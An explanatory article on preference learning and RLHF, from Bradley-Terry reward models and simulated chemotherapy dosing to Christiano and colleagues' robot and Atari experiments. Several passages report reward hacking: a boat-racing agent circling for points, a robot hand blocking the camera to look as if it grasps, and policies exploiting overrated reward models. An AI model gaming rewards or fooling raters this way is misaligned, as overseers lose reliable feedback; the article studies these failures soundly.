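# Learning from human preferences: from language models to clinical control

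## Intentions, preferences and rewards

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Engineers who use it do not have to write a formula for good behaviour. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to predict human judgements, and a second system then learns to behave in ways that the model scores highly. Developers used RLHF to turn programs that merely continue text into assistants that answer questions. Researchers also apply preference learning in medicine, to systems that dose insulin, treat sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), set ventilators and tune nerve stimulators.

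The judgements come from raters. A rater may be a paid labeller, a user, a clinician, a patient or another model.

### What a person wants and what a machine maximises

An intention is the result a person wants. A preference is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better than the other, which the person may state or show by choosing. A reward is a number, and training changes a machine's behaviour so that the number goes up. Preference learning derives the reward from people's preferences, in the hope that increasing it will produce the result they want.

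Suppose a student intends to get a good mark on an essay and asks a chatbot whether it is ready to submit. One reply correctly points out that the main argument rests on a misread source. Another praises the style and suggests two small edits. The student, tired and hoping to be finished, prefers the praise. A system trained on many such choices earns a higher reward for praise, and that reward doesn't account for the student's intention to get a good mark.

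Now suppose a patient with chronic pain tries two opioid doses for a week each and prefers the higher one, which brings more comfort and better sleep. The patient intends to live with less pain for years. Over the following months, the body grows tolerant, the higher dose relieves less pain than it did, and stopping becomes hard. A more careful student would have seen the value of the unwelcome reply, but even a careful patient could not have noticed the tolerance in the first week, because it had not developed yet.

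*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists several reasons why people prefer things that harm them: they may not know the consequences, they may be addicted, or they may give far too little weight to the future. Gabriel adds that preferences adapt to circumstances, so people used to deprivation ask for less. A patient who has been in pain for ten years might likewise settle for a poor result. Gabriel considers aligning AI instead with what a person would want if rational and informed, or with what is in the person's interest. Both alternatives require somebody to correct the preferences people express. In medicine this is usually a clinician, who can go by survival and organ function and so has much more guidance than a chatbot's developer.

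Ordinary RLHF makes no such correction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste alike and combines both into a single reward.

### Policies, states and trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces its terms using the example of a thermostat. The *state* is the situation the system faces, here the room temperature. An *action* is something the system can do, such as switching the heater on. The *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. One workable policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F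 and off at 70°F or above. A *trajectory* is a sequence of observations and actions, such as a night of heating or one patient's course of treatment.

Training aims at the total reward over a trajectory, called the return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The designer chooses γ, and the choice matters most when harm comes late. A harm 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its weight when γ is 0.99, but only about half of one per cent when γ is 0.9, so causing it barely lowers a policy's discounted total.

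A thermostat can learn by trial and error because a cold evening does little harm. In this approach, called online learning, the system tries out its policy in the world and learns from the results. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded trajectories and tries no new actions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) identifies two difficulties with the offline approach. The people who produced the records followed a different policy from the one the system should learn, and the records may hardly cover some of the actions that matter. If doctors almost never gave frail patients a high dose, their records contain little evidence of how frail patients respond to one. A common remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of any action in proportion to how poorly the data cover it.

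### Predicting text

A language model is also a policy. It observes the text so far, and its action is to choose the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers first *pretrain* it on a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training does this by minimizing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability.

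Nothing in this procedure checks whether a continuation is true or useful. Lambert gave the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, calendar facts and scraps of web-page data. Tülu 3 405B, a model with RLHF and other further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the right name, but the pretrained model had not been trained to treat the opening as a question.

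Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by instead writing more requests of the same sort. This is a reasonable prediction, since such a request on a web page could easily belong to a list of similar ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the pretraining objective "misaligned" for this reason and wrote that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent. Users can partly correct the problem by putting instructions or worked examples into the prompt, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes as achieving alignment "to some extent".

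### Three sources of a goal

If prediction is the wrong goal, the oldest way to specify a better one is a reward that an engineer writes by hand. Such a reward takes little compute and always scores the same outcome the same way, and for a thermostat one line is enough. It fails when what matters is hard to measure and the engineer instead rewards something that usually goes with it. Gabriel recalls a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and circled endlessly, collecting a high score without ever finishing the race. A reward for normal blood pressure tonight would be just as easy to write, but it would leave out the drugs' effects on the kidneys.

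A system can also learn from demonstrations, either by copying a competent person's behaviour or by inferring a reward that would explain it, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists four weaknesses of this approach: demonstrations do not in general identify the reward behind them, good ones must exist, the system struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. The first weakness matters in a hospital, where a doctor who holds back fluid may be protecting the patient's lungs or following the ward's habit, and the chart looks the same in both cases. Pretraining a language model also amounts to learning from demonstrations, most of them by people who did not intend to show a machine how to answer questions.

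With comparisons, a person only has to say which of two behaviours is better. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this is much easier than demonstrating the behaviour and does not require the rater to be good at the task. A patient who cannot program a nerve stimulator can still tell which of two settings hurts less. However, each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a system needs many of them. Comparisons also pass on the rater's mistakes, and Kaufmann and colleagues report an ongoing debate over whether systems will learn to exploit errors in human judgement or to steer people towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

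### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into a reward, most researchers use a formula much older than machine learning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Sports statisticians still use it to rank players from the results of their matches. The model gives every option a score r and assumes that

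P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises the figure to 88%.

A reward model is a model, usually a neural network, that learns to produce these scores. For each comparison in the data its loss is

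loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. The table gives the loss for a single comparison in which the model scores A above B.

| Score gap, A minus B | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

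A confident wrong prediction raises the loss far more than a confident correct one lowers it, so disagreement among raters limits the gap between two scores. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the data alone don't limit the gap.

The predicted preference between two options depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73% probability that the higher-scored option is preferred as scores of 3 and 2, so adding a constant to every score does not change the predictions. A reward model fitted in this way therefore has no natural zero. It can rank one treatment above another, but clinicians cannot tell from the score alone whether either is good enough to give.

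Kaufmann and colleagues apply the same formula to whole trajectories, replacing the score with each trajectory's return. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the ranking, but adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favours longer trajectories. This could change the ranking when patients' treatments last for different lengths of time.

### What the model assumes

The formula rests on three assumptions, and each can fail.

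The model gives each option a single score, and these scores have to account for every choice. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the score gaps add up, so A must beat C 88% of the time. The parameter count in Fang and colleagues implies that, for ten options, the model has to fit the probabilities of all 45 pairs with nine free numbers. Real preferences can be circular, and then no set of scores reproduces them. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. A patient might choose one drug over a second for pain relief, the second over a third for alertness, and the third over the first for cost. Raters also differ from one another, and pairwise choices alone cannot reveal what distinct groups of raters want.

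The scores of two options can be meaningfully compared only if a chain of similar comparisons connects them, a condition that *ResponseRank* (2025) discusses. If raters compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs, the data provide no basis for scoring a poem against a program, even though the reward model will still give each a score.

**Random error.** The logistic curve follows if a rater perceives each option's quality with some random noise and picks whichever seems better. This noise averages out over many judgements, but a bias shared by the raters does not. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who give a comparison only part of their attention and otherwise fall back on a default, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices can reverse the ranking they would give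 on reflection. A single score per option can still represent the choices that some of these defaults produce, so a reward model can predict those choices accurately without learning what the raters would prefer on reflection.

### From text to treatment

Clinical control means repeatedly adjusting a treatment, such as a dose or a device setting, in response to changes in the patient's state. In reinforcement learning terms, the clinician's decisions are actions and the course of treatment is a trajectory. Language models match clinical control less closely than this shared vocabulary suggests. In Lambert's account of RLHF on text, a trajectory is usually one step long. The model answers a prompt from a dataset and receives one score for the answer, and the next prompt does not depend on the answer.

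A rater can read a language model's whole answer before judging it, but treatment has delayed effects, and a dose that helps within an hour may cause harm over years. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes treatment rewards as a mixture of short- and long-term outcomes, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

Clinical actions can also be irreversible. Developers of language models routinely generate two answers to the same prompt and ask a rater to compare them, but a clinician cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting condition, because the second treatment begins wherever the first left off. Comparing treatments side by side therefore requires a simulator, a pair of similar patients, or a rater who can imagine how the patient would have responded to the other treatment.

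Finally, the patient's state is partly hidden. A language model can read the whole conversation, but a clinical system has only a chart, which *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) calls an "incomplete and noisy proxy" for the patient's real condition. Measurements arrive at irregular times, because clinicians order them when they judge that the patient needs them, and two patients may respond differently to the same dose. One response is to estimate the hidden state. *medDreamer* (2025), a system that recommends treatments from hospital records, does this with a neural network that takes in the available measurements, a marker for each missing one and the time since the last observation. A rater who compares two courses of treatment on paper works from the same incomplete chart. If the chart leaves out the same thing for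 every rater, their errors will tend in the same direction, and collecting more comparisons will not correct them.

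## Simulated chemotherapy: comparing treatments instead of scoring them

Researchers tried preference learning on a medical control problem, choosing monthly chemotherapy doses for simulated patients, years before they applied it to language models. In *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009), Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng had already trained a dosing policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires a numerical reward for every outcome. They assigned −60 for a patient's death, +15 for a cure, and 5, 0 or −5 for smaller changes in tumour size and in toxicity, the drug's harm to the patient's general health.

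Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues objected in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) that −60, the penalty for a death, was "a rather arbitrary number". They argued that a numerical reward is extremely hard to specify in medicine and will always be open to dispute. The chemotherapy reward required four thresholds and eight scores. It also let four cures offset one death, so a policy could score higher by curing five more patients even if one more patient died. Zhao and colleagues had set the penalty high because survival is the main outcome in most phase III trials, the large trials that usually precede a drug's approval. They acknowledged that they did not know how other numbers would change the resulting treatments.

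Cheng's team of four, which included Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, proposed comparing whole courses of treatment instead of scoring them. Their longer 2012 account, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adds a test of death rates.

### The simulated patient

Both teams used the same simulator. It tracks tumour size Y and toxicity X over six months. Each month the policy chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest acceptable dose, and the two quantities change by

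ΔY = 0.15 × max(X, X₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

ΔX = 0.1 × max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

where X₀ and Y₀ are the patient's starting values. A dose above 0.5 pushes the tumour down and toxicity up by the same amount, and a dose below 0.5 does the reverse. Toxicity also speeds up the tumour's growth, and the tumour adds to toxicity. A tumour that reaches zero never returns.

The chance of dying during a month is 1 − e^(−λ), where the hazard λ = exp(−4 + Y + X) is calculated from the values of Y and X at the end of that month.

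If a patient has a tumour size of 1.5 and toxicity of 0.5, then at a dose of 1.0 tumour size changes by 0.075 − 0.6 = −0.525 and toxicity by 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. The table compares these changes with those at a dose of 0.1.

| Dose | Tumour after one month | Toxicity after one month | Sum | Chance of death that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.975 | 1.25 | 2.225 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.055 | 0.17 | 2.225 | 16% |

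The risks are equal because the dose's two effects cancel out in the sum. But toxicity increases tumour size at a higher rate than the tumour increases toxicity, so in the second month the risk is about 21% after the high dose and 20% after the low one. While the tumour remains, a policy in this simulator can lower the risk of death only through such delayed effects.

### When neither treatment wins

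Cheng's team replaced the reward with a rule for comparing two six-month courses:

- If the patient survives one course and dies during the other, the course with survival wins.
- If the patient dies during both, neither wins.
- If the patient survives both, the rule looks at the highest toxicity during treatment and the tumour size at the end. A course wins only if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one.

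Economists call the last condition Pareto dominance. If the two courses in the example ended after one month and the patient survived both, neither would be preferred, because the high dose leaves a smaller tumour and the low dose leaves less toxicity.

A numerical score puts all courses in a total order, meaning that for any two, either one is better or they are equal. The rule above gives only a partial order, in which some pairs are incomparable. This is different from being equally good. If two courses were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better course. But shrinking the high-dose patient's tumour from 0.975 to 0.9 doesn't make the high dose better, because its toxicity is still much higher.

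A single score would hide this conflict. Suppose an engineer adds up tumour size and toxicity and prefers the lower total. The two doses tie at 2.225. Counting tumour size twice favours the high dose, with a total of 3.2 against 4.28, while counting toxicity twice favours the low dose, with 2.395 against 3.475. Someone who saw only the final scores could not tell that the choice of weights had decided the result.

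### Training a policy on comparisons

Fürnkranz and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated training patients, with starting tumour size and toxicity drawn at random between 0 and 2, and allowed monthly doses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. To compare two doses for a patient in a given state, they simulated 10 pairs of treatment courses. The two courses in each pair began with different doses and then followed the current policy. If one dose won significantly more often, by a sign test at the 10% level, they recorded it in the training data as the better dose for that state, so a six-to-four split did not count.

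The researchers trained six small statistical models on these records, one for each pair of doses. For a new patient, the models vote, and the policy gives the dose with the most support. The researchers then repeated the comparisons under the new policy, for at most 10 rounds.

This procedure can learn from a state even when no single action is clearly best. In a separate test on balancing a pendulum with nine possible pushes, one push significantly beat all the others in only 27% of states, but at least one pair of pushes differed significantly in 78%.

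The finished policy still has to choose a dose. The vote ranks all four doses even where the rule could not separate them, so the comparisons that happened to produce a winner also determine the trade-off between shrinking the tumour and limiting toxicity. The partial order shapes the training data, but the policy's output doesn't show a clinician where those two goals conflicted.

The researchers compared the learned policy with the four fixed doses and with random dosing on 200 new simulated patients. On average, the learned policy caused less toxicity than random dosing and left smaller tumours than a fixed dose of 0.4. No policy beat another on both measures. However, assigning patients to the fixed doses by lot could improve on random dosing, while no such lottery could beat the learned policy on both measures.

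Fürnkranz and colleagues also ranked the policies by each patient's chance of surviving all six months. The learned policy had the best average rank, and the result was statistically significant at the 5% level. They reported ranks instead of death rates, which leaves the size of the benefit unclear. Nor did they test their policy against the one trained on the disputed reward, which had already beaten every fixed dose in the 2009 study:

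| Policy in the 2009 study | Toxicity at six months | Tumour size at six months | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose 0.1 | −0.41 | 4.74 | 24.0% |
| Fixed dose 0.4 | 1.22 | 2.65 | 37.7% |
| Fixed dose 0.7 | 3.02 | 1.20 | 27.5% |
| Fixed dose 1.0 | 5.14 | 0.26 | 0.3% |
| Trained with −60 for death | 1.28 | 1.99 | 44.2% |

The study therefore showed that a policy can learn without a numerical reward, but not that such a policy treats patients better than one trained with a reward of −60.

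### The simulator as judge

The researchers compared these courses by applying their own rule to simulated outcomes, without judgments from clinicians or patients. Fürnkranz and colleagues called the need for a simulator "a strong prerequisite", since no real patient can restart treatment from the same state. The simulator does not represent any particular cancer, and Zhao and colleagues had not distinguished reversible from irreversible toxicity. According to the August 2026 review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, work on adjusting chemotherapy doses by reinforcement learning still uses simulated patients, and moving it into clinics depends on reliable simulators and careful evaluation.

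In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduced the number of judgements that the chemotherapy problem requires. Their program presents one new course of treatment at a time, and an expert says whether it improves on the best so far. In the experiment, a formula replaced the expert and selected the course with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. After about 15 answers, the program matched a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. However, the formula ranks every pair of courses and trades tumour size against toxicity one for one, so it brings back the kind of score that Cheng's team had set out to avoid.

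Xu, Kamra and Liu also used no human raters in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Two policies treat the same simulated patient, and a goal chosen in advance determines which course of treatment is preferred. The goal may be survival alone, or survival first, then a smaller tumour and less toxicity. A neural reward model learns to predict the preferred course under the Bradley-Terry model, and both policies train on its scores. The table shows survival in the chemotherapy simulator, with the spread over 10 training runs.

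| Method | Survival |
|---|---|
| Best fixed dose (0.4) | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| The 2012 comparison method | 21.8% ± 0.6 |
| Hand-written rewards based on the 2009 study | 18.8% ± 5.8 |
| +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% ± 3.0 |
| Best hand-weighted mix of goals | 29.0% ± 3.4 |
| Reward learned from comparisons of survival | 31.5% ± 1.4 |

The 2012 method gains about two percentage points over the best fixed dose. The same fixed dose gave 37.7% survival in the 2009 study, so the percentages are comparable only within each table. The learned reward does best, although its lead over the best hand-weighted mix is smaller than that mix's spread between runs. Xu and colleagues also tried rewards and penalties between 1 and 100 for survival and death. The values that worked well changed with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Replacing −60 with a better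 number would therefore not reliably solve the problem, which supports the original complaint about it.

In a second simulator, for sepsis, the policy decided when to filter the patient's blood and could observe only 8 of the 19 variables that drove the disease. Learned rewards gave slightly better survival than a hand-written reward, with 7% to 15% fewer procedures.

### What to do with pairs that have no winner

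In the cancer experiments, only about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs of treatment courses had a winner under the goal. Earlier researchers had mostly discarded pairs without one. When Xu and colleagues did the same, survival was poor, and the reward model predicted preferences of about 75% to 25% in pairs without a winner. They then kept these pairs and labelled each course as the winner with probability one half, which raised survival above 30%.

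That label makes sense when both courses end in death, but less sense when one leaves a smaller tumour and the other less toxicity, because it trains the reward model to score the two courses equally. In the one-month example, the model would learn to treat 1.08 units of tumour as exactly equivalent to 1.08 units of toxicity, even though nobody chose that trade-off.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the expert answer "incomparable" as well as "equally good". Its extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives each course a separate score for each objective. The sum of the score gaps between two courses determines which one the model favours, and a wide spread among the gaps makes "incomparable" more likely. For the two doses above, the gaps are +1.08 on tumour and −1.08 on toxicity. They add up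 to zero but are far apart, so the model treats the pair as a conflict rather than a tie.

This makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one in which every downhill path leads to the best fit. A model can fit the answer "incomparable" with large gaps of opposite sign, and it fits equally well if the signs are swapped. Halfway between these two fits, both gaps are zero, which would mean that the courses are equally good. The loss is higher there than on either side, so training can get stuck on the wrong side.

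Even a perfect record of the conflict does not determine which dose to give. An algorithm by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy for analysing clinical trials keeps several reward functions and finds every action that no other action dominates. A clinician could then choose from these actions.

### Rewards in order of priority

Some conflicts have an agreed answer because one objective comes first, as survival did in Cheng's rule. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a method that learns such priorities from comparisons. "Lexicographic" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Each objective has its own reward and a threshold below which a difference is too small to matter. For two objectives,

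P(A preferred to B) = P(A better on 1) + P(no significant difference on 1) × P(A better on 2).

The probability that A is better on objective i is σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ)), where σ is the logistic function, εᵢ is the threshold and αᵢ measures how consistent the choices are. With one objective and a threshold of zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Such priorities can make preferences circular, in which case no single score can reproduce them. Suppose options P, Q and R have rewards of −0.6, 0 and 0.6 on the first objective and 2, 0 and −2 on the second, and that both thresholds are 1. Ignoring random error, P beats Q and Q beats R on the second objective, because their gaps of 0.6 on the first are below the threshold. But R beats P on the first objective, because the gap there is 1.2.

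Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on another simulated cancer, in which the first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count at 5 or more and the second was to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 comparisons, the method predicted 92.4% of new ones correctly, against 89.1% for a model with a single reward. The test favoured the method because they had generated the comparisons from a priority rule of the same form.

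They also analysed real decisions in US records of liver transplants from 2019. Each time an organ went to one patient, they counted that match as preferred to giving the organ to anyone else on the waiting list. This produced about 2.45 million comparisons. They described each match by the patient's need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days of life the transplant would add).

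With a single reward, one day of need counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, whatever the size of the gap, so a patient with 100 days' greater need could lose the organ to someone who would gain about 160 days more from it. The ordered rewards put need first, and once the gap in need passed about 65 days, practically no difference in benefit could outweigh it. The US system likewise offers organs according to how sick patients are, and clinicians may then decline an offer and wait for a better match. The priority the method found may therefore reflect the allocation procedure more than clinicians' own judgement of who should receive the organ.

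## Simulated robots and Atari games: learning a reward from human comparisons

In the chemotherapy experiments, a formula made the comparisons, and the simulator could restart a patient from any state. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind instead had people compare pairs of behaviours, which usually began from different situations. They trained policies to move simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward or the game score. RLHF for language models descends directly from this work, although every task in it is a control problem, in which each action changes the situation for the next one.

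### Three processes at once

The method consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator and produces trajectories. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from these trajectories. A rater watches both and picks the better one.
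3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far, and the first process then uses the updated model.

The reward model assigns a reward to every step of a clip, and the sum of these rewards is the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry model. An Atari clip has 25 steps, so if the model gives each step of the first clip 0.04 more than each step of the second, the sums differ by 1 and the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is 73%. The rater judges only whole clips, but the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every step, which the fitted model supplies.

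A two-second clip is too short to show both an action and a harm it causes much later. The method can still penalise the action if the harm appears in a later clip and raters judge that clip worse. The reinforcement learning algorithm then attributes the low reward to the earlier action.

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The researchers told them to judge only what they saw in the clip, not how the situation had arisen. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to look first at movement to the right and use height only as a tiebreaker. So the researchers had already put much of the goal into words, including an order of priority, and used the comparisons to turn those words into a reward.

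### What the researchers added

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. Where the models disagree, the comparisons collected so far leave the reward uncertain.

The program used this disagreement to choose its questions. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the rater would see and kept those on which the three predictions varied most, so that the rater spent time on unsettled cases. The researchers called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), found no gain over random choice and dropped the ensemble. A better selection rule, from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026),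 beat a standard method by up to 30.8% in simulation when questions were few.

Another addition allows for careless answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater picks the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Real raters occasionally press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to

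0.9P + 0.05.

At a gap of 5, the unadjusted model predicts a 0.7% chance that the rater picks the worse clip, and the loss if that happens is 5.0. With the adjustment, the chance is 5.6% and the loss is 2.9. The loss from one answer cannot exceed 3.0 however large the gap, which limits the influence of a single mistake. The adjustment implies that at least 5% of answers will be wrong, and Ibarz and colleagues later measured error rates of 5% to 10% among their own raters.

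Raters could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A tie trained the reward model to predict even odds of either clip being preferred, and the program discarded pairs marked "can't tell". A rater who understood both clips but found one faster and the other safer had no separate way to report that conflict.

### How well the comparisons worked

Raters compared 700 pairs of clips for each of eight robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. At three to five seconds per answer, the comparisons took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. The Atari clips covered 275,000 of the policy's 50 million steps, or about half of one per cent. At the US minimum wage, the labour for one game cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing.

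On the robot tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons came close to policies trained on the true reward. To measure the effect of using people, the researchers also ran the method with synthetic comparisons, in which a program always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The instructions had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was a useful intermediate goal.

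In the driving game Enduro, a policy trained on human comparisons also beat one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm. A policy scores by overtaking cars, which it rarely does by chance, so the true score gives it little to learn from at first, whereas raters favoured any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even policies trained on synthetic comparisons never matched those trained on the true score. The researchers made only one run per task with human raters, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

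Rewarding progress can also backfire. In Pong and Breakout, raters working for Ibarz's team cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive.

Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Staff also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The reward worked, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

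A reward learned from comparisons can reflect only what raters can see. The standard robot rewards include a penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints), which the researchers removed because torque is invisible in a video. OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters approved of this until the researchers added thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

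### When the comparisons stop early

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic comparisons throughout so that careless raters could not explain the results. In the most informative test, they collected every comparison at the start of training, and the resulting policies performed poorly. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

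The likely cause is the narrow range of play in the early clips. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely beats its opponent, so the first comparisons provide much more evidence that missing is bad than that scoring is good. A policy that never misses does well on a reward fitted to such data and has no incentive to win the rally. If comparisons continue, some will pair a long rally with a winning shot, the rater will choose the winning shot, and the reward will change. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". In their full method, they collected a quarter of the robot comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest during training at a decreasing rate.

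Another test is relevant to the dispute over numerical rewards in chemotherapy. The researchers replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, which no human rater could supply. On the robot tasks, reward models trained on these totals did much worse than models trained on comparisons, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. In the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better. Asking raters to compare single frames instead of clips also worked badly on the robot tasks and would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

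### Why a reward model fails on unfamiliar behaviour

The reward model is a neural network, so it predicts a reward for any behaviour, including behaviour unlike anything in its training data. Those predictions may be too high or too low, and nothing in the data corrects them. Training a policy searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, so it tends to find behaviour whose reward is overestimated. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) attributes the strange behaviour that appears when feedback stops early to this overprediction.

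Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours are all worth 0, and a reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted reward among them will be about 3.2, which is higher than the score of a familiar behaviour correctly rated at 2. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the highest prediction to about 1.4, so the familiar behaviour ranks first. Averaging does not help if all five models make the same mistake, for instance because the same information is missing from every clip.

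In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues observed this effect in a simulated two-room building, where the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The original policy mostly stayed there, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer room. They then froze the reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch. With a single reward model, many of the new policies did far worse than the original because they pursued falsely high rewards. With an ensemble of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The ensemble had hardly affected the original policy's performance, so testing that policy alone would not have revealed the benefit. Researchers have since applied ensembles to language models, for example in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

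A reward model can also be trained on too little bad behaviour. In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues let the policy train for longer between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. That policy performed better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward performed worse. The comparisons came almost entirely from good running, so the reward model probably learned little about how to tell a new policy's better early attempts from its worse ones.

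Ibarz and colleagues ran the same kind of test in nine Atari games, with reward models frozen at the end of successful runs. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than those trained alongside the reward models. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed because the policies had found behaviour that the reward models overrated. When comparisons continued during training, raters could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common. The team found lasting exploitation only with frozen models, although scores sometimes fell temporarily even with continuing feedback.

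Later evidence shows that continued questioning is only a partial remedy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which the policy performed poorly after 50 rounds of fresh comparisons, even though the reward model predicted preferences accurately. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that repeated rounds reduce over-optimisation, in which real quality falls as the predicted reward rises, but that the improvement levels off after about three rounds. A clinical policy that learns only from preferences in past hospital records lacks even this partial remedy, because all its comparisons predate the behaviour it will produce.

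### From simulation to physical machines

Falling repeatedly during 70 hours of training can damage a physical robot. One solution is to learn in simulation and transfer the finished policy to the robot, as Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. They trained a 220-gram drone with four rotors to fly continuous vertical loops. One rater gave 1,000 usable answers, and training and rating together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

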